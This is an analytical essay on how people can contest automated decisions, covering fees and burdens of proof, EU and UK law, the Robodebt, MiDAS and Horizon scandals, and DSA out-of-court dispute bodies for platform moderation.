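For a £200 claim, the deposit is £30. On average, a person who files wins £34, loses £24.90 of the deposit and spends £10 worth of effort, a net loss of 90p. For a £2,000 claim, the deposit is £300, and a person who files wins £340 on average, loses £249 of the deposit and spends the same effort, a net gain of £81. The 500 people with large claims therefore file, the others do not, and reviewers correct 40 errors. If the deposit is 25 per cent, filing a large claim also loses money on average (£340 − £415 − £10 = −£85), so nobody files.

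Good reasons change this by telling people whether the refusal was wrong. Only those who know it was wrong then file, and they do so with either deposit because they expect to win four times out of five. Explanations that reveal only wrong facts fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes that 60 of the 100 wrong refusals came from a wrong fact about the person and 40 from a badly coded rule, an error nobody can detect from the letter.

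| What people can tell from the letter | No deposit | 15% deposit | 25% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 cases, 80 errors corrected | 500 cases, 40 corrected | No cases |
| Whether the agency got a fact wrong | 1,000 cases, 80 corrected | 60 cases, 48 corrected | 60 cases, 48 corrected |
| Whether the refusal was wrong | 1,000 cases, 80 corrected | 100 cases, 80 corrected | 100 cases, 80 corrected |

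In the middle row, either deposit deters all 40 people affected by the coding fault. They can see that the agency had their facts right, so they think their chance of success is only 13 per cent. Yet their challenges are the ones that could lead the agency to fix the rule for everyone. Combining a deposit with a short, factual explanation would therefore work well for finding individual mistakes but poorly for finding software faults.

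With no deposit, everyone files, however vague the letters are, so a free challenge is most valuable where explanations are poor. Operators should have to explain their decisions properly before they can charge for challenges. Reasons still matter when filing is free, though. The example assumes that reviewers spot 80 per cent of wrong refusals whatever the person writes. If they spot only 40 per cent when the person can't point to the mistake, free filing corrects 40 errors instead of 80.

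### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One change would let operators rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even when a human could have made the decision. Operators could then automate more decisions, but people would keep the right to contest them.

The proposed change to Article 12 could do more to make challenges harder and more expensive. Operators could refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". They would also need to show only reasonable grounds for believing a request was excessive. The Commission had people like the newsletter subscriber in mind, but the literal wording could also apply to someone who wants their file to appeal against a refused benefit. That person would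 then have to justify the request before learning why the benefit was refused.

None of this is law yet. In March 2026, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a first compromise among governments that removed several of the Commission's changes to the GDPR, though EDRi still wanted the whole proposal rejected. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate. The current Articles 12 and 22 remain in force until the Parliament and Council agree.

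The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D and drops the general ban. Operators can make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. They must also acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

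The British rules apply where there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. If a quick approval by a clerk is enough, an operator can avoid the safeguards with five minutes' work. If the clerk has to look at the evidence, people would have a right to contest many refusals that officials now describe as human decisions.

Unlike Article 22, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit scores, public benefits and recruitment. A person whom such a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that used the system to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right to have the decision reviewed, so they have to seek a review by another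 route, such as an appeal to a benefits tribunal. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Commission had proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so people may have to wait longer to rely on Article 86 in practice.

### The case for a right to contest, and who does the work

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban have made the fullest case for a right to contest AI decisions. They start from a principle that courts and public bodies have long accepted, that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Most American proposals rely instead on audits and impact assessments of whole systems. These can reduce errors, but they do little for a person who has already suffered one. An audit might show that 10 per cent of the agency's refusals are wrong, but none of the 100 people affected would learn from it that their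 own refusal was a mistake.

Kaminski and Urban would extend the right to decisions by private companies, and they compare the GDPR with existing schemes for challenging such decisions. One is the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law on credit card bills. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount. By comparison, Article 22 leaves almost every detail to the operator. Pursuit quotes Kaminski as doubting that a company whose interests differ from its users' will give them a fair process without more guidance.

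The main objection is that individual rights shift work from the organisation that made the mistake to the people it harmed. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) support contestability in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, but acknowledge that people with less time, expertise or access may be left out, and that separate complaints may not solve a problem that affects many people. When Australia consulted on its AI ethics framework in 2019, organisations and members of the public similarly argued that a right to contest should not be the only safeguard, because people differ in their ability to contest decisions.

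In the running example, if everyone files, 1,000 people each spend £10 worth of effort so that reviewers can correct 80 mistakes. That is £125 of their time for each correction, before counting what the agency pays for reviews. Much of the search for the system's faults is done by the people who know least about it, and 900 of the 1,000 had nothing to gain except a wrong approval.

That is a good reason not to rely on challenges alone, but it doesn't justify abolishing them, since the 80 people who got their money back would otherwise have had nothing. The shift of work also depends on how the operator runs the process. At present, someone who gets a vague refusal may wait a month for the explanation and another month for the review. An operator that put the explanation in the refusal letter would save these people the first month, and would receive fewer challenges because some people would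 see that the decision was right.

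## The burden of proof: who must show that the system was wrong

People can learn from an explanation which fact an agency got wrong, but somebody still has to prove the error. HMRC left it to the families it suspected of living abroad to prove that they were not. If the law had required HMRC to prove its suspicion before stopping a payment, HMRC would have had to check its own payroll records.

### Evidence, thresholds and defaults

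Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely for several different rules. Suppose the agency in the running example refuses a woman £2,000 because its records show an income of £1,450 a month, while she says she earns £1,100. The rule on producing evidence determines whether she or the agency must obtain her payslips. The standard of proof determines how convincing the payslips must be. If her employer has gone bankrupt and nobody can find any payslips, a default rule determines who loses, and this rule is the burden of proof in the strict sense.

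The less evidence there is, the more it matters who bears the burden of proof. If an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, all of them might contest without either side producing any evidence. If the people bear the burden, all 100 wrong refusals stand. If the agency bears it, all 1,000 people are approved, which corrects the 100 wrong refusals but adds 900 wrong approvals.

Changing the standard of proof trades one kind of error against the other more gradually. Suppose everyone contests and the reviewers sort the cases by how strong the evidence is that the refusal was wrong. They find strong evidence in 40 cases, of which 36 are wrong refusals. The evidence is fair in another 50 cases (30 wrong refusals), slight in 80 (14 wrong refusals), and almost absent in the remaining 830 (20 wrong refusals).

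| Reviewers reverse if the evidence is | Real corrections | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals left standing | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 36 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| At least fair | 66 | 24 | 34 | 58 |
| At least slight | 80 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The middle row shows the usual civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be right. It produces the fewest total errors, which is a good argument for it if both kinds of error do equal harm. But a wrong refusal may cost a family its rent, while a wrong approval costs the agency a small part of its budget. Accepting slight evidence instead corrects 14 more wrong refusals and adds 66 wrong approvals, so it is worth doing if a wrong refusal does at least about five times as much harm as a wrong approval.

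### Kaplow's argument about behaviour

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares setting a threshold of proof to deciding whether to operate on a patient. Sensible doctors weigh how much the operation would help people who have the disease against how much it would harm people who don't, rather than operating whenever the disease is more than 50 per cent likely. Kaplow adds that high stakes alone don't justify a high threshold, because they usually make both wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act more harmful.

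Kaplow's main argument is that a threshold also affects what people do before any case arises. If weak evidence is enough to punish someone, fewer people will risk doing harm, but some will also avoid lawful and useful activities for fear of a mistaken accusation, an effect he calls *chilling*. The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm the rule would prevent and how much useful activity it would discourage. The probability that a particular person did wrong barely reflects either of these. Weak evidence should be enough when the harm is severe and easy to deter and little lawful activity is at risk, but the evidence should be very strong in the opposite case.

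A stricter standard of proof can lead to more false accusations. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest claimants of fraud, and only 1,000 honest people claim because others are afraid of being accused. It makes 100 false accusations. The agency then requires stronger evidence before accusing anyone, the rate falls to 6 per cent, and 2,000 honest people claim. False accusations rise to 120, although each honest claimant is less likely to be accused and another 1,000 people get money they are due.

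Kaplow treats decisions about the future, such as licences and drug approvals, as a different kind of case, much closer to the doctor's. A benefits agency makes both kinds of decision. Whether to pay someone next month resembles a licence, so the agency can weigh the two errors as in the table. A demand to repay old benefits, or a fine for fraud, concerns past conduct and may scare people away from claiming at all. Kaplow also mentions that demanding strong proof makes it harder for officials to abuse their power. People usually make this argument about criminal trials, but it can also apply when the state brings a civil case.

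The theory doesn't give an agency a number to use. Kaplow accepts that the necessary facts vary by setting and are hard to obtain. The article also leaves aside who must produce evidence and who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Those rules caused most of the harm in the next three cases.

### Robodebt: an average that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. These totals come from Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, an article on the public inquiry that reported in 2023.

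The department took a person's annual pay from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight while on benefits. This works only for people who earn the same all year. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Many people claim benefits because their income has changed, so the department was using the method on the people it suited least. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes Professor Whiteford, who analysed the data for the inquiry and had warned about the flaw in 2017. The inquiry's preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report*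 (2023), calls averaging "patently unreliable" when there is no other evidence.

Robodebt's unreliable income estimates need not have done so much harm if officials had used them only to decide which cases to investigate. Previously, officers examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. Self-Employed Australia, which reproduces the inquiry's findings, reports that under Robodebt people instead received an income figure and had to supply details that contradicted it. If they didn't, the department automatically raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand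 the same documents itself.

This arrangement looks cheap to the department even when each case that gets checked costs more overall. Suppose an official can get the payslips for A$20, while a former worker needs A$100 worth of time to find them. For 1,000 people, the department would spend A$20,000. If it leaves the job to them and only 150 manage it, they spend A$15,000 worth of time and the department spends nothing. The other 850 are left with the debt whether or not they really owe it.

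According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

### MiDAS: fraud findings that people heard about too late

Michigan's MiDAS system began deciding unemployment fraud cases by itself in October 2013. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a government lawyer told a court hearing the state also ran it on claims from the previous six years. So people had to defend claims they had made as early as 2007.

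Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 many accused people could not appeal in time because the agency had failed to notify them properly. A lost or late letter had the same effect as admitting fraud. The state then took money from people's pay and tax refunds, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The system also made money for the agency, whose revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche.

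Published error rates for MiDAS range from 85 to 93 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The auditor's 92 per cent is the share of appeals in which officials did not uphold the fraud finding. The 93 per cent, which the state has acknowledged, applies to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. In most systems these two rates could differ widely, but here they are almost equal, which suggests that the people who appealed had no better cases than the rest. Applied to Psyche's count of 40,195 accusations, the published rates would mean that the state falsely accused between 34,000 and 37,000 people.

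The lawsuit began in 2015, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). According to University of Michigan (2024), the people it covers will get back more than the agency wrongly claimed from them. But it covers only about 8,100 people. Their lawyer explains in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database that a state Supreme Court ruling on time limits excluded the others. So most of the people the state accused lost their claim to compensation because of a deadline, and many had already lost their appeal the same way.

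### Horizon: the presumption that computers work

English criminal law sets a very high standard of proof, but it failed to protect hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters, who run local post offices. Their accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted them on this evidence. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number convicted at more than 900.

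The prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it did not have to prove that Horizon worked. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer printout to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had made no difference. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody shows otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for evidence on whether to change the rule, recounts this history.

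To rebut the presumption, a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster could see only the figures on a screen, while the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company behind Horizon, held any record of faults. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that it can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants".

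Chakrabarti wanted to bring back section 69. Levitt replied that this could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because computer evidence now includes text messages, driving licence records and doctors' notes (Parallel Parliament). Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, since a prosecutor could try to satisfy it with a statement from someone who sincerely believed the system worked.

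In March Chakrabarti proposed a narrower rule. Courts would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, they would have to be satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He said the criminal courts in those countries were still functioning. Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal after Levitt promised to address the problem through court procedure rules instead of legislation (Parallel Parliament).

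The reform has since moved slowly. On 1 May 2026 the committee that writes these rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, and warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026)). The committee's next amendments, made on 29 June and mostly in effect from October, did not change the rules on second-hand evidence, to which the draft belonged, or remove the presumption (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026)).

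### When withholding evidence loses the case

*Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new law on defective products, takes the opposite approach to Robodebt. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, injured people normally still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the manufacturer holds much of the evidence, and the law firm CMS reports that many respondents to a consultation before the law described the burden of proof as an obstacle.

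Under Article 9, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can require the manufacturer to present the material in a form that people can understand without an expert (Freshfields). If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to prove that it was not.

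This changes a company's incentive to disclose evidence. Suppose a company has a damaging test report and faces a claim for €10,000. It has a 90 per cent chance of losing if it discloses the report and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so withholding the report saves it €7,000 on average. If withholding the report made the company almost certain to lose, it might as well disclose it. A company with a favourable report would want to disclose it anyway.

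Article 10 also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the product is too complicated for the injured person to prove this even after the manufacturer has disclosed everything. The claimant still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Complex software is an obvious candidate for this presumption. The reasoning behind the rule, as quoted in National Law Review, is that manufacturers know more about their products than the people they injure.

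The directive would not help the 1,000 people in the running example. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, so people cannot use it to recover a refused benefit, and it is aimed mainly at manufacturers. But legislators could apply the same presumption to refusals. An agency that could not show the reviewers which data and rules it used would then lose the case unless it had other proof that it was right.

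### Weak claims and good paperwork

Critics can fairly object that such a rule would help people who were rightly refused. Suppose the agency has lost the files on 100 of its 1,000 refusals, at random, so that 10 of them were wrong and 90 were right. If everyone contests and the agency automatically loses the 100 cases without a file, 82 wrong refusals are corrected instead of 80, and 171 people are wrongly approved instead of 90.

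That is a terrible exchange if the agency keeps losing files. But the 83 extra payments, averaging £1,100 each, cost it about £91,000. If it could keep a proper record of all 5,000 decisions for £5 each, it would spend £25,000 and prevent both the automatic defeats and the extra wrong approvals. Reviewers could also use the files to find mistakes that the person's letter does not mention.

The effect on who contests a decision is also smaller than it might seem. With a £50 fee and £10 worth of effort, someone whom the agency rightly refused £200 needs a 30 per cent chance of winning to make a challenge worthwhile, and normally has a 10 per cent chance. If nobody knows whose file is missing, the agency would have to lose about 22 per cent of its files before weak £200 claims became worthwhile. If filing is free, everyone contests anyway.

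The objection is much stronger against a rule that makes the operator prove everything, because some facts are known only to the person, such as whether a partner has moved in. HMRC could not easily have proved from its incomplete travel data that a family had stayed abroad. If it had to keep paying until it had proof, some people who had emigrated would go on receiving Child Benefit for years. An operator that cannot prove its refusals were right may also stop serving people whose circumstances are hard to document, which is a form of Kaplow's chilling. It makes more sense for people to prove facts about their own lives that only they can document, and for the operator to produce whatever it holds or can easily obtain.

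The remaining complaint is that operators would put their effort into record-keeping instead of better decisions. Whether they would depends largely on how courts treat small lapses. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Product Liability Directive* that nobody yet knows whether a merely technical breach of the disclosure duty will trigger the presumption of a defect. If it does, a careful company that misfiles one document could lose to a claimant with no case, while a careless one with good records could win. A court can reduce this risk by asking whether the missing document would have helped to settle the dispute.

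Robodebt shows the more serious limit of a disclosure rule. The department could have produced the tax data, the average and the sum it calculated from them for each of the 400,000 people, and the debts would have been just as wrong. Disclosure would have helped people who contested a debt by showing them how the department had calculated it, but the department would still have won by default against everyone who did not reply.

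To prevent that, the operator would also have to show that its method can support the conclusion it draws. An annual total cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so the department would have had to ask the employer before it claimed a debt. The operator need not prove in every case that the computer works, a burden that worried the English rule committee. It could have its system tested once, and again after each major change, and use the results in every dispute. A £100,000 test of a system that makes 100,000 decisions costs £1 per decision. Under the English presumption, each of the more than 900 sub-postmasters would have needed their own expert to look for the same faults, and access to the other side's software.

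## Charging the operator: platform disputes, ombudsmen and mass arbitration

The party that has to prove a point usually pays for the evidence. Someone also has to pay the reviewer, and the law can require the operator to do so. The European Union did this for online platforms in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. *Moderation Made in Europe* (Gradoni and Ortolani, 2024) points out that platforms' algorithms make millions of decisions a day about posts and accounts. Few of the resulting disputes are worth taking to court.

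In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia asked Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Facebook had taken the photo down although the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. The reviewers thought the photo should be restored for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes this case and many others with worse outcomes.

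### The free complaint inside the platform

Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They can contest the removal of their own post, the suspension of their account, or a refusal to remove somebody else's post. By February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions this way, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30 per cent), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

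No fee scheme could have produced that many corrections, since hardly anyone would pay to get a single post back. But the 30 per cent measures how often platforms reversed their own decisions on review, so some of the other 115 million may also have been wrong.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested how platforms respond when a user asks them to remove someone else's post. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that its lawyers considered illegal. According to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), the platforms removed fewer than half after a simple report. When HateAid complained about the refusals, it won 24 per cent of its complaints in 2024 but only 7 per cent in 2025.

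The success rate of complaints to Instagram fell from 33 per cent to zero, while answers came faster. About a third took more than a week in 2024, but nearly all came within three days in 2025. HateAid chose the posts by hand and its own lawyers judged them, so the figures do not measure the platforms' general accuracy. They do show that a free, quick complaint can be of little use to the person who makes it.

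Platforms also decide how much effort a report takes. On Facebook, HateAid needed five clicks to report a threat as a breach of the platform's own rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. Only the longer route gives the user the right to a prompt decision with information about how to contest it.

### Who pays for an outside review

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to any independent body in the EU that a national regulator has certified to handle that type of case. They do not have to complain to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its ruling does not bind either side, but the platform must deal with it in good faith.

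Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) sets out the unusual rule on costs when a user takes a platform to a dispute settlement body. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fee, which must be reasonable and no higher than the body's costs. Even if the platform wins, the user does not have to reimburse that fee or cover the platform's own costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith. If the user wins, the platform refunds the nominal fee and any reasonable expenses.

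Each body sets its own prices. Daniel Holznagel's *Art. 21 DSA Has Come to Life* (Verfassungsblog, November 2024) compares the first four bodies. ADR Center's *Service Fees* gives the current prices of an Italian body certified since then.

| Body | Fee for the user | Fee for the platform, ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, Ireland (2024 plan) | €5, refunded if the user wins | €95 |
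| User Rights, Germany (2024) | None | About €200 to €700 |
| ADROIT, Malta (2024) | None | About €500 |
| Online Platform Vitarendező Tanács, Hungary (2024) | About €10 | About €125 to €400 |
| ADR Center, Italy (current) | None | €500, or up to €1,500 for a complex case |

Appeals Centre Europe originally said its €5 fee was meant to prevent abuse. It has since dropped the fee, and its *FAQs* now list filing as free.

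### A fee for being challenged

Charging a platform the same fee whether it was right or wrong encourages it to avoid disputes but gives it no particular reason to avoid mistakes. Under the 2024 plan of Appeals Centre Europe, a platform would have paid €95 for a case it lost and €90 for a case it won, because the body would have kept the user's €5 fee when the platform won. Where users pay no fee, that €5 difference disappears.

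Discounts for giving in early add to the problem. ADR Center charges the platform €250 if it reverses its decision before the ruling and €500 if it doesn't. If Facebook rightly removes a post and the author goes to ADR Center, Facebook pays €250 more to defend its decision than to restore the post. Holznagel argues in the Verfassungsblog article that such discounts may lead platforms to reverse good decisions to save money. He adds that users can in effect punish a platform financially for moderating at all.

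Platforms cannot avoid the fees by restoring every post they remove, because the person who reported a post can also go to a dispute body. The fees push platforms to favour whichever side is more likely to complain. If a post insults a small minority, that side could be the poster and his followers, or a well-organised charity.

Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that early reversals ended 35.8 per cent of that body's completed cases. At a Slovak body the share was 10 per cent (16 of 165 cases). Within User Rights, one platform reversed its decisions early in more than half of its cases and another in about 2 per cent, so the discount cannot be the only explanation. The figures also do not separate mistakes that a platform recognised from sound decisions that it abandoned to save a few hundred euros.

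### Losing by default

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions. It could review the disputed content in only 2,907 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of these (59 per cent). In the other 7,378, the platform sent nothing to review, and the body decided for the user by default after 30 days.

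Counting default decisions as reversals would raise the rate from 59 to 88 per cent, but a default decision shows only that the platform did not supply the content. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Across all platforms, reviewers saw the content in fewer than 150 account-suspension disputes and reversed only about a third, the lowest rate for any type of dispute. If the cases they could not review were similar, users won by default thousands of disputes that they would have lost on the facts.

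The platforms give several reasons for sending nothing. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, told Jahangir (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, that they sometimes cannot find the post. YouTube objected that the centre's privacy safeguards were too weak. Hughes called this misleading and said other platforms had signed data agreements far more quickly. YouTube later signed one too.

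More often the dispute is about what the law covers. Article 21 applies to decisions about content, and platforms argue that many suspensions punish behaviour instead. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten dispute bodies, accepts that this is sometimes true, for instance when someone runs a network of fake accounts or spreads malware. But it reproduces refusals that name no post or specific rule, and it says platforms also cite behaviour when they suspended someone for a series of posts. Without the evidence, nobody outside the platform can tell whether a suspension was for behaviour or content.

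Some platforms also refuse disputes if the penalty has already ended. In one of the network's examples, a user posted on 25 November about a candidate in an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. When the user complained to a dispute body, the platform said there was nothing left to dispute. If that argument succeeds, platforms can avoid outside review by keeping their penalties short.

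Default decisions are supposed to penalize a party for staying silent. Under the EU's new product liability law, a manufacturer that withholds evidence risks losing the case and paying damages. A platform that withholds a post also loses, but it can leave the account suspended. It may still owe the fee, since ADR Center, for one, charges €500 even if the platform never replies. That amount gives a company the size of Meta little reason to hand over the post.

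### Rulings that platforms may ignore

User Rights measures outcomes in two ways. It counts how often the platform ends up treating the content as the ruling recommends, including when the ruling is in the platform's favour. Eder and colleagues put this at about 90 per cent for TikTok and 13 per cent for Meta. User Rights also counts how often the complainant got what they wanted, either because the platform gave way early or because it carried out a ruling in their favour. That happened in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent against Meta.

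These platforms work under the same law and deal with the same body, so the difference comes largely from each company's choices. Other compliance figures are also low. HateAid took 50 disputes to outside bodies, and platforms failed to carry out 35 per cent of the decisions it received. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three anti-hate organisations and knows of only a handful that they carried out. It does not get consistent reports, so the true number may be higher.

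Shavell's result, that a decider can stray from the right answer by as much as a challenge costs, assumes that a successful challenge corrects the decision. If a platform can ignore the ruling, it risks only the fee. Users contest about 82 million decisions a year through platforms' internal systems. If outside bodies took on 60,000 disputes a year at €500 each, the fees would total €30 million. Spread over those 82 million decisions, that is about 36 cents each, less than a careful human review would cost.

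Platforms face other pressure to carry out rulings. Gradoni and Ortolani (2024) note that a platform that ignored every ruling would breach its duty of good faith, and users could claim compensation. Platforms must also publish how many rulings they carry out. Very large platforms must reduce the risks that their services create for society, and the DSA lists carrying out these rulings as one way to do that. Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the rulings are valuable even when platforms ignore them, because together they expose patterns. In disputes that digiQ, a Slovak group, brought to Hughes's dispute settlement body, the reviewers disagreed with the platforms 84 per cent of the time, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that filters had missed or nobody had assessed.

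A regulator could do a lot with that information, but it does little for the people the posts attack because, as Hughes himself reports, most of the posts are still online. The pattern could also partly reflect selection, since the three organisations chose which posts to dispute. They won 68 per cent of more than 1,000 reviewed cases, which make up over a third of everything that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. Without those cases, its overall reversal rate would be roughly 54 per cent.

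### Do bodies that live on case fees favour the people who complain?

Dispute bodies earn money from each case and users choose which body to use, so a body that often sides with users might attract more cases, and the platform would have to pay for each one. Shortly before Appeals Centre Europe opened, the industry association CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, warned about excessive fees, users shopping around for a friendly body, and organised mass complaints. CCIA Europe's *Implementation of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2024) recommends limiting fees, requiring users to complain to the platform first, and charging users a small fee that is refunded if their complaint is legitimate.

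Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, looked at these incentives before it certified Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) reports that staff pay depends neither on the number of disputes nor on their outcome, and that the fees for platforms did not exceed estimated costs. The regulator monitors those fees. Charging the platform whether it wins or loses also helps, because a body then earns no more from a case by deciding for the user.

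The body still has an interest in handling more disputes. Its salaried reviewers can be neutral in every case, but their managers depend on a steady supply of disputes. Default decisions worsen the problem, since a body that charges €500 when the platform does not reply may have very little to read. Freshfields expects that platforms may challenge the bodies' invoices in court, partly because nobody yet knows what counts as a reasonable cost.

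The decisions do not look like those of a body that sides with users to win customers. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in 69 per cent of disputes over misinformation that the platform had left up, in all 19 over restricted goods, and in about two thirds of the suspensions it could examine. Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights each reject about half of the disputes they receive because they are ineligible. User Rights reverses platforms' decisions more often, in 72 per cent of the cases it examines in substance. It could be more generous to users or get stronger cases, and nobody can tell which without a second review of the same files.

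Gradoni and Ortolani (2025), in *Vying for the Scales*, worry about the opposite bias, toward platforms. Platforms have to pay for the dispute bodies, so they gain if cheap and friendly ones take most of the market. Appeals Centre Europe started with a $15 million grant from a trust that Meta had set up and funded, and it charged platforms much less than its competitors did. Its founding directors were trustees of that trust. The Irish regulator made it appoint more directors without such ties, and was satisfied that the body was independent of Meta.

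Platforms can also favour a dispute body by carrying out its rulings, since users have little reason to choose one whose rulings a platform always ignores. In 2024 Gradoni and Ortolani expected platforms to use this power strategically, perhaps by promising to carry out every ruling from the bodies they trusted. Dispute bodies therefore gain from ruling for users, who choose where to take their disputes, and from ruling for platforms, which choose whose rulings to follow. So far, Meta's payments do not seem to have won it lenient rulings. Where reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with Instagram's decisions to leave posts up 71 per cent of the time.

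The €5 fee would have done little to prevent mass complaints. Someone with a 59 per cent chance of winning would lose about €2 on average, far less than the value of the time spent filling in the form. A group filing 1,000 disputes would have to pay €5,000 upfront, which may lead it to drop its weakest cases, but the platforms would owe €95,000 under the 2024 plan. A charge only for frequent filers could be much higher without affecting people with a single dispute.

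### An ombudsman that charges both sides

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service introduced a charge of this kind in April 2025. It settles complaints against banks, lenders and insurers, including those about loans and insurance claims that software helped to refuse. Customers pay nothing, and in 2025–26 a firm paid £650 for each case after its first three in a year, whether it won or lost. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the firm, so a bank cannot refuse to follow it, as Meta does with most rulings from User Rights.

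A firm that settles a complaint itself avoids the flat case fee, so a bank facing a baseless £200 complaint saves £450 by paying the customer. Claims companies, which usually keep a share of the compensation, could file in bulk at no charge. Their cases succeeded less often than those that customers brought themselves.

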